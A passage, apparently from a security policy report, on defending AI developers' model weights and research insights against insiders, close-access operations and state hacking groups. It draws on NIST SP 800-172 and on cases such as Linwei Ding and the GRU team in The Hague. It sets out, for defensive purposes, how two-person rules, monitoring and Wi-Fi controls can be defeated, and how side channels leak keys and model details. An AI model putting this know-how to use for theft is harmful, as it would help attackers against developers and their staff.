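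This requirement could also keep a coerced employee silent if the developer handles it badly. An engineer who reports the threat against her brother gives her employer adverse information about herself, and may expect to lose her access and perhaps her career. The developer can reduce that fear by promising in advance to move such employees to other work at full pay, and by helping them contact the FBI.

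The September 2025 draft of Revision 3 withdraws both requirements. The current baseline partly covers them by requiring contractors to rescreen staff under specified conditions. The draft also adds a requirement to monitor accounts for unusual activity, such as logins at odd hours or from unfamiliar places, which NIST says "may reveal rogue behavior by individuals". Such monitoring suits a private employer because it covers everyone and requires no knowledge of anyone's family. It would be less likely to detect a careful insider who opens the usual files during office hours.

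Awareness training could help staff recognize a recruiter. The 2021 edition requires feedback to participants and their supervisors after practical exercises, and its discussion of training warns that adversaries may target people outside the workplace. The draft's version of this requirement keeps the exercises but no longer mentions feedback. The examples in both editions are mostly emails, websites and malicious links. A developer's training should also cover generous consulting offers and free conference trips, which are common ways to begin a recruitment.

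### The two-person rule in numbers

Dual authorization is NIST's name for the two-person rule. CMMC Level 3 omits both this rule and enhanced screening. NIST's 2025 draft applies dual authorization to privileged commands and any other actions the organization lists. An AI developer could require two people to approve every transfer of model weights out of its security domain.

If *n* people have access and each has an independent chance *p* of being compromised, the chance of at least one compromised person is

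1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

and the chance of at least two is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* − *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1).

The first two rows below set *p* at 1 percent, an invented figure. The last row is explained after the table.

| People with access | At least one compromised | At least two compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 100, independent risks | 63% | 26% |
| 10, independent risks | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| 10, shared risk of being targeted | 6.5% | 2.6% |

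The two-person rule forces a thief to find an accomplice, whereas without it one compromised person may be enough for a theft. For a group of 100, the rule lowers the risk from 63 to 26 percent. Cutting the group to ten people lowers it more, even without the rule, and doing both lowers it to 0.4 percent.

Two compromised people in a group of 100 also have to get their requests to each other. If software chooses the second approver at random from the other 99 people, each request has about a 1 percent chance of going to the accomplice. Ross and colleagues suggest rotating the duty to make collusion harder, which has a similar effect if the insiders cannot predict the schedule.

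Inattention may be a bigger problem than collusion. If an honest approver lets through one in ten disguised requests, the insider's chance of success on a single attempt rises from 1 percent to about 11 percent. An approver who sees dozens of legitimate requests a day may let through more.

A foreign service picks a group because of what its members can access, so it is wrong to assume that their risks of being compromised are independent. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a service targets the group of ten, and that each member then has a 10 percent chance of giving in. The average risk per person is still 1 percent, but the chance of at least two compromised members rises from 0.4 to 2.6 percent, as the last row shows. If the service does target the group, that chance is 26 percent, about the same as for 100 people with independent risks.

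The real figure could be higher, because a first recruit can tell the service which colleagues are in debt and who approves requests without reading them. The service might not need a second recruit if it can steal another approver's credentials. The draft lists stolen credentials among the risks that dual authorization reduces, and the rule does help when the attacker has only one account.

However, every approach risks exposing the service. If nine people refuse and each independently has a 30 percent chance of reporting the approach, the chance that at least one reports it is 96 percent. Training people to report approaches, and treating them well when they do, may therefore strengthen the two-person rule more than adding a third approver would.

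### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding joined Google in 2019 to develop software for its supercomputing data centers, and his job gave him access to confidential information about them. Between May 2022 and the spring of 2023, he copied files from Google's network to a personal Google Cloud account. The US Department of Justice put the number of files at more than 500 in its first indictment, announced in March 2024, and at more than 1,000 in a second, announced in February 2025.

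According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, the trial evidence included more than 2,000 pages describing Google's AI chips, its custom network card and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The trade secrets were about infrastructure, not model weights.

While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of Rongshu, a Chinese startup, and then founded another called Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that, according to prosecutors, he didn't tell Google about either. While he was in China promoting Zhisuan, an intern scanned his Google badge several times to make it look as if he was in the office.

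The first indictment describes how Google found out. Ding had pasted material into a notes app on his work laptop and converted it to PDFs, which helped him avoid detection. In early December 2023 Google noticed some newer uploads. Ding told an investigator he had made them to keep a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Later that month he downloaded the older files to his own computer and resigned. Google then learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It cut off his access, searched his past network activity and found the earlier uploads, about 19 months after they began.

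A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. On August 20 Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The trade secret convictions stand, although Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

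On September 1 Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge considered too low (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). Prosecutors had asked for 70 months (Soha, *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc*). Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine (Business Today, *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*). In October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities connected with him (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

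Ding looks more like a volunteer than a recruit, since the court record does not establish that any state directed him. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that Judge Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in his August ruling. At sentencing, however, he described it as systematic and brazen. An insider with professional help would probably have been harder to catch.

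Enhanced screening might not have stopped Ding, because nothing public suggests a warning sign in his past. Dual authorization would have helped only if Google had required it for ordinary documents he was allowed to read, which is hardly practical. The adverse-information requirement fits the case much better. If Google had restricted his access and audited his old activity in early December, it might have found the earlier uploads about three weeks sooner. The intern with the badge also shows how easily a favor for a colleague can defeat a security measure.

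### Twitter and the North Korean workers

Saudi Arabia recruited at least one Twitter employee with money. Ahmad Abouammo managed the company's media partnerships in the Middle East and had access to users' private account details. An official close to Mohammed bin Salman, now the crown prince, gave Abouammo a luxury watch, and at least $200,000 went to a bank account in a relative's name in Lebanon. Abouammo looked up information about critics of the Saudi government. In 2022 a jury convicted him of crimes including acting as an unregistered foreign agent, and a judge sentenced him to three and a half years in prison.

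American prosecutors also charged Ali Alzabarah, an engineer who they say looked at the data of more than 6,000 Twitter users in 2015, though his job did not require it. The New York Times reported in 2018 that Western intelligence officials had warned Twitter about him. The company put him on leave, and he flew to Saudi Arabia the next day. He has never stood trial. Twitter had acted on adverse information much as SP 800-172 would later require, which protected the remaining data but not what he had already seen. Limiting each employee's access to what the job needs, a baseline requirement, could have prevented much of the damage.

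North Korea places large numbers of IT workers in companies. They apply for remote jobs under stolen or invented American identities. Accomplices in the United States keep the company laptops in their homes so that the workers seem to be logging in from there. One accomplice, Christina Chapman of Arizona, helped workers get jobs at more than 300 companies, and in July 2025 a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

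Most of these workers seem to want wages, which help fund the North Korean government, but some also steal data. In June 2025 the Justice Department described one case at a California defense contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. A person overseas had used a company laptop to reach technical files, some of them export-controlled.

The security training company KnowBe4 hired a North Korean worker in 2024 after four video interviews and a background check. The check came back clean because the worker used a real American's identity. KnowBe4 discovered the problem when malware started loading on the new employee's laptop. Any employer can make this scheme much harder by meeting new staff in person and handing them their laptops, but a wealthier intelligence service could send an agent who passes the in-person check too.

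Two recent cases involve companies that build leading AI models, but neither has been shown to be state-directed. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential material about its Grok model before leaving for OpenAI. In February 2026 prosecutors charged three engineers with stealing trade secrets about processors from Google and other companies and sending some to Iran. The engineers allegedly photographed computer screens, which avoids file-transfer monitoring and any two-person rule for transfers.

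### Knowledge that leaves in a person's head

An insider can also steal an idea, such as a way to make training much cheaper. A 2026 RAND report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues calls such ideas "algorithmic insights" and identifies 44 ways to steal them. The insights are spread across code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people. Some take only a few lines of code or a brief conversation to pass on, so an insider could disclose one over dinner without leaving a trace in the company's logs.

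RAND's main recommendation is compartmentalization, dividing knowledge so that few people hold a complete insight. One team might know how a developer selects its training data, and another how it schedules the training run. An insider recruited from either team could then reveal only part of the method. The weak point is the few research leaders who have to combine the parts, and a capable intelligence service would concentrate on them.

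The report sets out five security levels for insights, matched to the same classes of attacker as the levels for model weights. The two lowest mostly extend ordinary company practice. Level 3 adds formal classification of information, compartments and measures against insiders. Levels 4 and 5 may involve isolated facilities, intensive vetting and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. RAND thinks some of these measures would need government support and years of preparation.

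SP 800-172 can support part of this. For instance, the draft includes a requirement for role-based access, which could keep one team out of another's files. But role-based access cannot control what colleagues tell each other at lunch, and strict compartments would slow down researchers who learn a great deal from such conversations.

A foreign company can also hire a researcher away from an AI developer. California, where many AI developers are based, generally does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. The researcher is still not allowed to disclose trade secrets, but the boundary between a secret and general expertise is often unclear, and the former employer is unlikely to see what the researcher shares abroad.

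### Vetting by nationality

A developer that excluded people from certain countries to reduce the risk of coercion would lose a great deal of talent. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that in 2022 about 38 percent of top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, compared with 37 percent in the United States. Many who stayed might also feel unwelcome. In a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, published in 2023, 72 percent said they did not feel safe as researchers. The Justice Department had ended its China Initiative in 2022, after several prosecutions of academics collapsed.

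Exclusion would also harm far more innocent people than compromised ones. Suppose 400 of a developer's 1,000 researchers come from one country, whose government has compromised four of them and one of the other 600. Excluding the 400 would remove four compromised people and 396 innocent ones, and leave one insider who could still steal the weights.

Supporters of stricter vetting reply that they are concerned about coercion, not loyalty. A researcher whose parents live under a coercive government can face a threat that most colleagues never will, and clearance investigators routinely consider such ties. SP 800-53 offers an optional citizenship check for systems that hold specified information, but CSF Tools' *PS-3* shows that no standard baseline includes it.

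The argument about family ties is reasonable, but citizenship is a poor measure of them. An American citizen may have in-laws in Moscow, and a Chinese citizen may have no close relatives left in China. A citizenship check would also have missed Abouammo, who was an American citizen, and the North Korean workers who used American identities.

A better approach is to keep the group with access to the weights as small as possible and examine each member individually, by the same criteria. If only ten of 1,000 people can approve a transfer, the developer can discuss possible pressure with each of them and offer help if it occurs. The other 990 can keep working under the access limits and monitoring that apply to everyone. This approach protects algorithmic insights less well, because far more than ten people need to know them to do their jobs.

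## Operations that need physical closeness

An intelligence service that can't recruit anyone at an AI developer can still send people to the developer's building, or to the hotel where its researchers stay during a conference. Close access operations like these need people or devices physically near the target, and the Defense Science Board associates them with Tier VI. The enhanced requirements would make close access attacks over Wi-Fi considerably harder. They offer less protection against burglary and hidden devices, and very little against spies who read the signals that equipment gives off.

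### Four kinds of close access

| Kind | What the attacker needs | What it can yield |
|---|---|---|
| Covert entry | A way past locks, guards and cameras, or a believable reason to be inside | Drives, documents and photographs, or a chance to plant a device |
| Device left on site | One visit, power, and a way to collect what the device records | Conversations, keystrokes or a lasting connection to the network |
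| Attack over Wi-Fi | A radio within range and usually a valid password | Much the same network access as an employee has |
| Reading emissions | A sensor near the equipment, time, and knowledge of how the equipment behaves | Encryption keys, text on a screen, some facts about a model |

A hidden device often exposes the person who collects from it. In 1999 the FBI noticed a Russian diplomat who kept turning up outside the State Department. Investigators then found a listening device in the molding of a seventh-floor conference room.

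A computer's radio signals, power use and faint noises change with the data it is processing, so a spy who measures them can learn about that data. In 1985 the Dutch engineer Wim van Eck showed that someone hundreds of meters away could reconstruct the picture on a computer screen from its radio emissions. In 2013 Daniel Genkin, Adi Shamir and Eran Tromer worked out a laptop's encryption key from the high-pitched sound of its electronics. The attack took less than an hour, using either a phone beside the laptop or a better microphone four meters away.

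### The Russian team in The Hague

On April 10, 2018, four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, flew from Moscow to Amsterdam on diplomatic passports. They were targeting the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the international body that oversees the ban on those weapons. The Netherlands Ministry of Defence's *Remarks Minister of Defense, 4 October in The Hague* describes the operation day by day.

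The officers rented a Citroën C3 and, on Friday, April 13, parked it in a Marriott hotel car park bordering the OPCW headquarters, with the trunk facing the building. The trunk held equipment for breaking into the OPCW's Wi-Fi and intercepting login details, with the antenna under a jacket. Dutch military intelligence stopped the operation at 4:45 that afternoon and escorted the four men out of the country the same day.

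They left a lot of evidence behind. One had kept the receipt for a taxi from a street behind a GRU barracks. Records on a laptop showed that its owner had been in Lausanne in 2016 and, in 2017, near offices in Kuala Lumpur that were investigating the shooting down of flight MH17. The men also had train tickets to Switzerland and had been researching a laboratory there that works for the OPCW.

The Dutch service had spotted them on April 11 during its routine tracking of foreign agents, with some intelligence from a partner service. Nothing in the account suggests that the OPCW noticed anything itself. An AI developer would probably depend on its government in the same way, because its cameras would cover only its own property, and the car in this case was in a hotel's car park.

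American prosecutors charged seven GRU officers in October 2018, including these four. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking*, the indictment alleges that colleagues in Russia tried remote hacking first. A team traveled only when remote hacking yielded no passwords, or only accounts without enough access. After the team gained access, it passed that access back to Russia.

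The alleged operation in Lausanne is closer to what an AI developer might face. In September 2016, two of the officers broke into the Wi-Fi of a hotel hosting an anti-doping conference, and through it into a senior Canadian official's laptop. Others then used the official's credentials to enter his or her organization's network in Canada. AI researchers also take laptops to conferences, where the data center's guards and cameras can't protect them.

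### An attack through the neighbors' computers

In 2022, the security company Volexity investigated a network break-in that didn't require anyone to be physically near the target. The victim was an unnamed organization in Washington with projects related to Ukraine, and the attack began just before Russia's invasion. TechTarget's *Volexity details Russia's novel 'Nearest Neighbor Attack'* (2024) explains how it worked.

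The attackers first obtained three employees' passwords by trying likely ones on the organization's accounts. The passwords didn't work on the organization's public services, which required a second proof of identity. Its Wi-Fi required only a password, but the attackers were thousands of miles out of range, so they broke into organizations in nearby buildings until they found a computer with both a wired connection and a Wi-Fi adapter. They controlled that computer through the wired connection and used its adapter to join the first organization's network.

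Volexity thought it had removed the attackers. After a quiet month they came back through the guest Wi-Fi, which the organization believed was completely separate from its internal network. One system was reachable from both networks, and staff had not reset an account password the attackers knew.

Volexity attributed the attack with high confidence to Fancy Bear, because the intruders used a tool that Microsoft considers unique to that group. The Netherlands Ministry of Defence says Fancy Bear is the GRU's Unit 26165, to which two of the officers in The Hague belonged. The same unit therefore seems to have carried out both operations, using a rental car in 2018 and somebody else's computer in 2022.

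This removes the usual reason for treating close access as rare, which is that police can arrest the officers involved. Volexity notes that the intruders it investigated ran no risk of being "physically identified or detained". If a defender discovers such an attack, the intelligence service loses a connection and perhaps a tool. A criminal group with no officers abroad could also use the method, so a Wi-Fi intrusion is no longer good evidence that a state was responsible. MITRE ATT&CK's *Wi-Fi Networks* (2025), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, lists both a nearby team and a compromised neighbor as ways in.

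The remote version needs a poorly protected neighbor, a suitable computer within range and a working password, and it cannot unplug a drive or hold a sensor against a chip. It weakens the assumption that wireless attacks need officers on the spot, but weakens it much less for the other three kinds.

### Ordinary physical rules and the enhanced requirements

The baseline lets only authorized people near an organization's systems. According to CSF Tools' *3.10*, these people carry badges or similar credentials, and the contractor decides how strong the credentials need to be. Contractors must also protect and monitor the building and its supporting infrastructure. In a discussion reproduced in Truyo's *PE.L2-3.10.2*, NIST suggests guards, sensors or cameras, along with locked wiring closets and locked or disconnected spare network jacks. The newer edition of the baseline, summarized in CSF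 Tools' *03.10*, adds detail on keeping a list of who may enter, removing people from it when they no longer need access, and reviewing entry logs.

These rules should stop a casual thief, and an inactive network jack would hinder someone trying to plug in a device. These measures would be less effective against a professional team. For example, an intruder using a copied badge would appear in the log as an authorized employee.

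The 2025 draft of Revision 3 requires alarms and cameras, which the 2021 edition did not. It also requires the organization to authorize and record components entering or leaving, if they are of a type it has listed. If drives are listed and someone checks, a technician can't simply carry one out. A cleaner could probably still get a small recorder through in a pocket.

Two requirements outside the physical family also help. One requires two qualified people to wipe storage media that the organization specifies, partly because a single person might falsely claim to have done it. This is useful in a data center, where a discarded drive may still hold model weights. The other requires penetration testing, which Ross and colleagues say can cover physical as well as technical controls. A developer could have testers try to walk into the building, but it could also meet the requirement with a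 test conducted only over the network.

SP 800-172's requirements are strongest on Wi-Fi. The 2021 requirement that bars unknown or unchecked devices from the network would probably have blocked the neighbor's computer in Washington, which had a valid password but wasn't one of the victim's machines. CMMC Level 3 keeps this requirement. SP 800-172 mentions physical location as one factor such a check could use, but that would not have helped here because the computer was close by.

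The draft also requires organizations to authorize certain connections inside their systems and periodically review whether each is still needed. Such a review might have found the system that connected the guest Wi-Fi to the internal network. MITRE ATT&CK similarly recommends separate networks for wired and wireless equipment and a second proof of identity for Wi-Fi.

### ICD 705 and TEMPEST

The government has much stricter rules for buildings that hold its most sensitive intelligence. Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 705, which the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2010, governs the rooms where people may handle it. An official must accredit each room before anyone uses it. The accompanying specifications cover walls, doors, locks, alarms and how much sound may escape. Builders follow a construction security plan, and occupants generally leave their phones outside.

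TEMPEST is the government's name for the study and control of emissions that could reveal secrets. The main measures are distance, metal shielding, filters on power lines, and keeping equipment that handles readable secrets apart from equipment that handles only encrypted data. A specialist reviews each facility and may decide that it needs few extra protections, for instance if outsiders cannot get near it.

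SP 800-172 refers to neither set of rules. SP 800-53 has a control against leaks through electromagnetic signals, but the draft's physical protection family does not include it. The table compares what each set of rules offers.

| Threat | Baseline | Enhanced requirements | ICD 705 and TEMPEST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert entry | Badges, entry logs, monitoring | Alarms and cameras; perhaps a test of the building | Specified walls, locks and alarms, which an official approves |
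| Device left on site | Locked closets and network jacks | Control of listed components; checks on devices that join the network | Control of builders and of personal electronics |
| Attack over Wi-Fi | Authorization and encryption of wireless access | Checks on each device; review of internal connections | Wireless equipment mostly kept out |
| Reading emissions | Protected cables, which help against wiretaps | No dedicated physical requirement | Distance, shielding and filters where a specialist requires them |

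NIST's choice is reasonable for a contractor's drawings, since shielding a machine shop would be expensive and an attacker could get the drawings more easily by burglary or hacking. An AI developer would also struggle to run a large data center under ICD 705, because technicians and replacement parts go in and out all day. It could more realistically build a single ICD 705 room for the staff who manage encryption keys, or for discussions of unreleased training methods.

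### A short key or a terabyte of weights

The risk from emissions depends on how much data the spy needs. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel have tested how fast malware on an isolated computer could signal to a nearby receiver. The first two rates below are from their tests. The third is an assumed speed for copying to a portable drive, and the times are calculated from these rates.

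| Route | Rate | 256-bit encryption key | One terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the speed of a cooling fan | 900 bits per hour | 17 minutes | About 1 million years |
| Changing the computer's power use, measured at its supply cable | 1,000 bits per second | Under a second | About 250 years |
| Copying to a portable drive | 1 gigabyte per second | Instant | 17 minutes |

Attackers can therefore realistically use these weak signals to steal a key, but not to steal the weights themselves. Someone inside the data center with a drive has a far better chance of taking the weights, so covert entry is the most likely way that physical closeness would lead to the theft of a whole model.

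A stolen key is useless without an encrypted copy of the weights, but an intelligence service might obtain the two separately. It could steal a backup drive that nobody guards carefully because its data is encrypted, and later capture the key from a machine that uses it. Changing the key after the drive disappears doesn't protect the stolen copy. A developer can make the second step harder by keeping keys inside security chips designed to leak very little, though the TEE.fail attack on server memory shows that such protection can fail against someone with physical access to the machine.

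Researchers have also recovered information about AI models directly from the hardware running them:

- Lejla Batina and colleagues reported in 2019 that electromagnetic measurements of small microcontrollers revealed both the structure and the weights of simple neural networks.
- Henrique Teles Maia and colleagues showed in 2022 that a $3 magnetic sensor on the power cable of a graphics processor could reveal how a network's layers were arranged, but they did not recover its weights.
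- BarraCUDA, an attack by Péter Horváth and colleagues, used electromagnetic measurements to extract weights from Nvidia's Jetson modules, which are small computers for robots and cameras.
- TPUXtract, from North Carolina State University, recovered the layer settings of models on Google's Edge TPU, a small accelerator for devices outside data centers.

BarraCUDA is the most relevant to theft because it extracted actual weights from an Nvidia processor, but that is still far from copying a leading model. The researchers had the device in front of them and could measure the same calculation many times. A leading model is spread across many accelerators, each of which processes several customers' requests at once and sits among thousands of similar machines. The model's size is also a problem, since recovering a trillion weights at a hypothetical 1,000 per second would take about 32 years.

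Learning a model's architecture looks more feasible, because a description of its layers is short. A developer that keeps its architecture secret has more reason to worry about a sensor on a power cable than a developer that has published its architecture.

### Leased halls, shared offices and construction crews

Many AI developers rent space in other companies' data centers and have offices in ordinary commercial buildings, so they control less of their surroundings than a military contractor that owns a fenced site.

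In a leased data center, the landlord usually runs the front gate, the cameras and the visitor list. Other customers may have legitimate access to the same hall, with only a wire cage between their servers and the developer's. An intelligence service could set up a company and rent the next cage, which would give its staff a reason to visit at night with equipment. The developer can ask for a separate hall or put its own cameras and locks inside the cage. It also needs the right to see the landlord's entry logs, and should get that right before signing the lease.

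Wi-Fi creates a similar problem in an office tower, because the tenants above and below are within radio range. A small firm upstairs may have no security staff. The service could rent that floor or, as in Washington, break into the firm's computers from abroad. Walls in such buildings are seldom soundproof, and researchers may discuss unreleased methods beside a window or leave them on a whiteboard. Like OpenAI's internal forum, such offices may lie outside the security domain that the enhanced requirements cover.

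Cleaners, electricians and cooling engineers need to enter places that most researchers never see. The draft allows an organization to set citizenship requirements, but only for people who access the protected system, so the requirements would not cover an electrician who works above the ceiling and never logs in. Escorts help if they understand the work well enough to recognize a device that doesn't belong on a cable.

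Construction is the best time to hide a device in a building, as the Soviets did with microphones in the new American embassy in Moscow. AI developers and their landlords are building data centers quickly, with large crews and several layers of subcontractors. Vetting everyone would slow the work and might not be possible. It would take less work to vet only the crews that install the cables and close up the walls in the few rooms that will hold keys and network equipment, and to photograph those walls before they are closed.

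### Whether the risk is worth taking

The case in The Hague supports the view, which many people would hold, that such operations are too costly and risky to be common. The GRU lost its equipment, the Dutch published the names and photographs of four officers, and investigators got evidence about other operations from a laptop. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, GRU officers traveled after remote methods had failed, and a service that can steal what it wants remotely has little reason to send officers abroad.

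Good network security creates the situation in which the GRU allegedly sent officers in person. A developer that has adopted the enhanced requirements in full may have blocked the cheap methods, and Nevo estimates that stealing a model's weights saves hundreds of millions of dollars or more. The trip to The Hague took four people, a small car and a few days. The officers' personal risk was also modest, since the Dutch sent them home instead of putting them on trial. Officers without diplomatic passports could face prison, but a service can hire local people for some of the work.

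The more valuable the target, the more damage from failure a state can risk. Suppose a hypothetical operation has a 20 percent chance of success and costs little to mount. If success is worth $500 million, the operation breaks even when failure costs the service $125 million, since 0.2 × 500 equals 0.8 × 125. If success is worth $5 million, it breaks even at $1.25 million. Nobody can price a diplomatic scandal that precisely, but one that would deter a state from stealing a subcontractor's drawings might not deter it from stealing a leading model.

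The reply is persuasive for the few developers with the most valuable models, and weaker for everyone else. It also doesn't show that all four kinds of operation are equally likely. A developer with limited money should probably secure its Wi-Fi first, because attackers can now exploit it from another continent and the fix is cheap. Encrypting stored weights and controlling which drives leave the building come next. Shielding whole data centers against emissions can wait, since the weights are too large to leak that way.

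## Threat intelligence and threat hunting that depend on government information

In The Hague, Dutch intelligence apparently noticed the Russian team before its target did. Companies also often learn from outsiders that someone has broken into their networks. SP 800-172 requires organizations to hunt for intruders and to use threat intelligence, which is information about who attacks, how they work and what traces they leave. An AI developer can do most of the hunting itself, but governments hold much of the information about the most capable intelligence services and often can't or won't share it.

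### The requirements

The 2021 edition leaves several blanks in these requirements, which the CMMC rule fills in for Level 3 contractors. An indicator is a trace of a known attack, such as the address of a server the attacker used.

| Subject | 2021 edition | CMMC Level 3 | 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security operations center | Operates for a period the agency sets | Around the clock, though staff may be remote or on call | Required, with no operating period |
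| Threat intelligence | Guides system design, monitoring, hunting and recovery | Open or commercial sources at least, plus any from the department | A program for sharing intelligence with other organizations |
| Threat hunting | At set intervals, after set events, or both | Ongoing at irregular times, or when something suggests a need | A standing capability, used at set intervals |
| Outside indicators | Guide intrusion detection and hunting | The same sources as for threat intelligence | Staff collect them from chosen sources and pass them to chosen people |
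| Advanced analytics | Software helps analysts predict and identify risks | No blank to fill | The organization names the tools and the systems they cover |

Keeping one analyst in the operations center around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or slightly more than four people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness. This is a modest expense for a leading AI developer but a large one for a machining company.

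ND-ISAC, the defense industry's information sharing center, says that irregular hunts should have no identifiable pattern. An intruder who can read the security team's calendar could stay quiet during a scheduled hunt.

The draft also adds requirements to analyze suspicious behavior, track current threats and share intelligence automatically. For example, an organization might make logins stricter when the threat rises. Ross and colleagues warn that a sophisticated adversary may be able to retrain analytic software to treat malicious activity as harmless, so people still have to watch the results.

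The 2021 edition is more explicit about government help. It mentions that government sources offer "qualified nonfederal organizations" unclassified indicators based on classified information. The discussion doesn't explain who qualifies, and the sentence doesn't appear in the draft's sections on hunting and indicators.

### A hunt from start to finish

A threat-hunting hypothesis is useful if it predicts something the hunters can check. For example, if an intruder is using a stolen account to look for an AI developer's model weights, some account should have logged in to the weight servers from a machine it had never used before.

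They then work out which data would show this. They need the servers' login records and a list of who uses which machine. This company keeps logs for 90 days, so the search can go back only that far.

The search finds 200,000 logins, including 900 in which an account appears on a particular machine for the first time. New laptops and new employees explain all but 40. The hunters ask the account owners about these in person, because an intruder may be reading the company's email, and 38 turn out to be harmless. In the other two, someone used an automatic backup program's account on a laptop in the finance department, where the program has no reason to run.

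The hunters pass this finding to the incident response team, which copies the evidence and looks for other machines the intruder controls before disconnecting anything. Unplugging the laptop at once might warn an intruder who still had another way in.

Finally, the hunters write a detection rule that raises an alert whenever a program's account logs in from an employee's machine. They test it on the old logs, where it would have raised only the two genuine alerts. A rule covering every first-time login would have raised ten alerts a day, and the analysts might soon have stopped reading them.

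A hunt that finds nothing is good evidence that there is no intruder if the logs would have recorded one, but not if half of the servers keep no logs. NIST published assessment procedures alongside Revision 3, and an outside assessor can confirm that hunts take place. It is much harder for the assessor to tell whether the hunts would find a skilled intruder, because that depends on what the logs record.

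### Indicators and behavior

Software can compare every file and connection on a network with millions of known indicators. This costs little and catches attackers who reuse their tools. But an attacker can give a malicious program a new hash by changing one character, and can get a new address by renting another server. In 2013 the security researcher David Bianco introduced the "pyramid of pain", which ranks types of evidence by how hard they are for an attacker to change. Hashes and addresses are near the bottom, and the attacker's habits and methods are at the top.

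Indicators also go out of date. In August 2025, agencies from 13 countries published IP addresses used by Chinese state-sponsored hackers, including some that dated from 2021. The agencies warned that the hackers might have stopped using some of them, and advised defenders to investigate the addresses before blocking them.

The more basic limitation is that someone has to catch the attacker before anyone can share an indicator. Suppose an attacker uses the same tools against *m* other organizations, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of finding and reporting them before the attacker reaches the developer. The chance that the developer gets a warning is

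1 − 0.95^*m*.

This chance is 99 percent with 100 other targets, 79 percent with 30, and 23 percent with five. An OC5 operation might build its tools for a single developer, in which case the chance is zero, however quickly companies share what they find. An advance indicator could then come only from someone watching the attackers prepare, usually another intelligence service.

Threat hunters can still look for behavior, because thieves have to take certain steps whatever tools they use. They have to get access to an account or machine, find the weights, read them, and move either the weights or a key that unlocks a copy. The draft's requirement on behavior analysis also covers decoys, which let defenders learn from what an intruder looks for and when.

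An attacker's behavior helps threat hunters only if it differs from normal work. The difference is hard to see in AI research, because researchers also start jobs at three in the morning and copy enormous files between servers. Restricting the servers that hold model weights to a few approved programs and network routes makes hunting easier, because anything else stands out.

### Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon

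Two Chinese campaigns show how long intruders can stay when defenders rely on recognizing malicious software. Microsoft publicly described the first, Volt Typhoon, in May 2023, the same day American and allied agencies issued a warning. The group had broken into communications, energy, transportation and water organizations. The agencies later concluded that it was preparing to disrupt them in a crisis, which matches the third objective in NIST's definition of an APT, getting into position to act later.

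Volt Typhoon mostly used stolen accounts and the administration tools already on its victims' machines. These programs were legitimate, so hashes were of little use for detection. The group also sent its traffic through hacked routers in American homes and small offices, so its connections seemed to come from ordinary local addresses. In February 2024 the agencies reported that it had kept access to some victims for at least five years.

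One victim was a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. The FBI called the utility in November 2023 to say it might have been hacked. According to the security company Dragos, which helped investigate, the intruders had been in the network for more than 300 days. The warning came late, but the utility might not have found the intruders without it.

Salt Typhoon broke into at least nine American telephone and internet companies, according to a White House count in December 2024. It collected call records and, for a small number of people, the contents of calls and messages. Cisco's security researchers found that the intruders had kept access to one organization's equipment for more than three years. They worked largely on routers, which are harder to monitor than ordinary computers.

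Jen Easterly, then director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), said in January 2025 that the agency's hunters had first found the group on federal networks, before they understood it was part of a larger campaign. Their findings, along with tips from companies, helped investigators access servers the hackers had rented. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) credits later cooperation between companies and the FBI with containing the hackers in the United States and getting information to 80 other countries.

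Neither case depended on government information alone. Microsoft, Cisco and other companies supplied much of the public evidence, and CISA found Salt Typhoon on federal systems by threat hunting rather than through a spy. But many victims seem to have needed someone else to tell them where to look. A call from the FBI could help an AI developer in the same way, if the developer has kept enough logs to act on it.

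### Channels for government information

An AI developer's access to these channels depends partly on whether it has a defense contract.

| Channel | What it provides | Without a defense contract |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department's contractor sharing program | Indicators and reports, some of them classified, and malware analysis | Closed |
| National Security Agency's (NSA) Cybersecurity Collaboration Center | Free security services and exchanges between analysts | Services generally closed; some exchanges possible |
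| CISA | Public warnings, indicator feeds and joint planning | Open |
| FBI victim notices | A warning that the FBI has found signs of a break-in | Open, but nobody can request one in advance |

The Pentagon's program once admitted only contractors with security clearances. Since April 2024 it has also accepted contractors without clearances if their systems handle protected defense information. A developer that stores controlled unclassified information (CUI) under a defense contract would therefore probably qualify, but one that sells the department an ordinary subscription might not.

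The NSA center offers its free services to companies with a defense contract or subcontract, or with access to the Defense Department's non-public information. One service blocks connections to known malicious addresses. The center also works with selected technology and security companies, because they can see attacks that the agency can't. In 2023 the NSA set up its AI Security Center as part of this organization. A leading developer without a contract might get a meeting there but isn't entitled to one.

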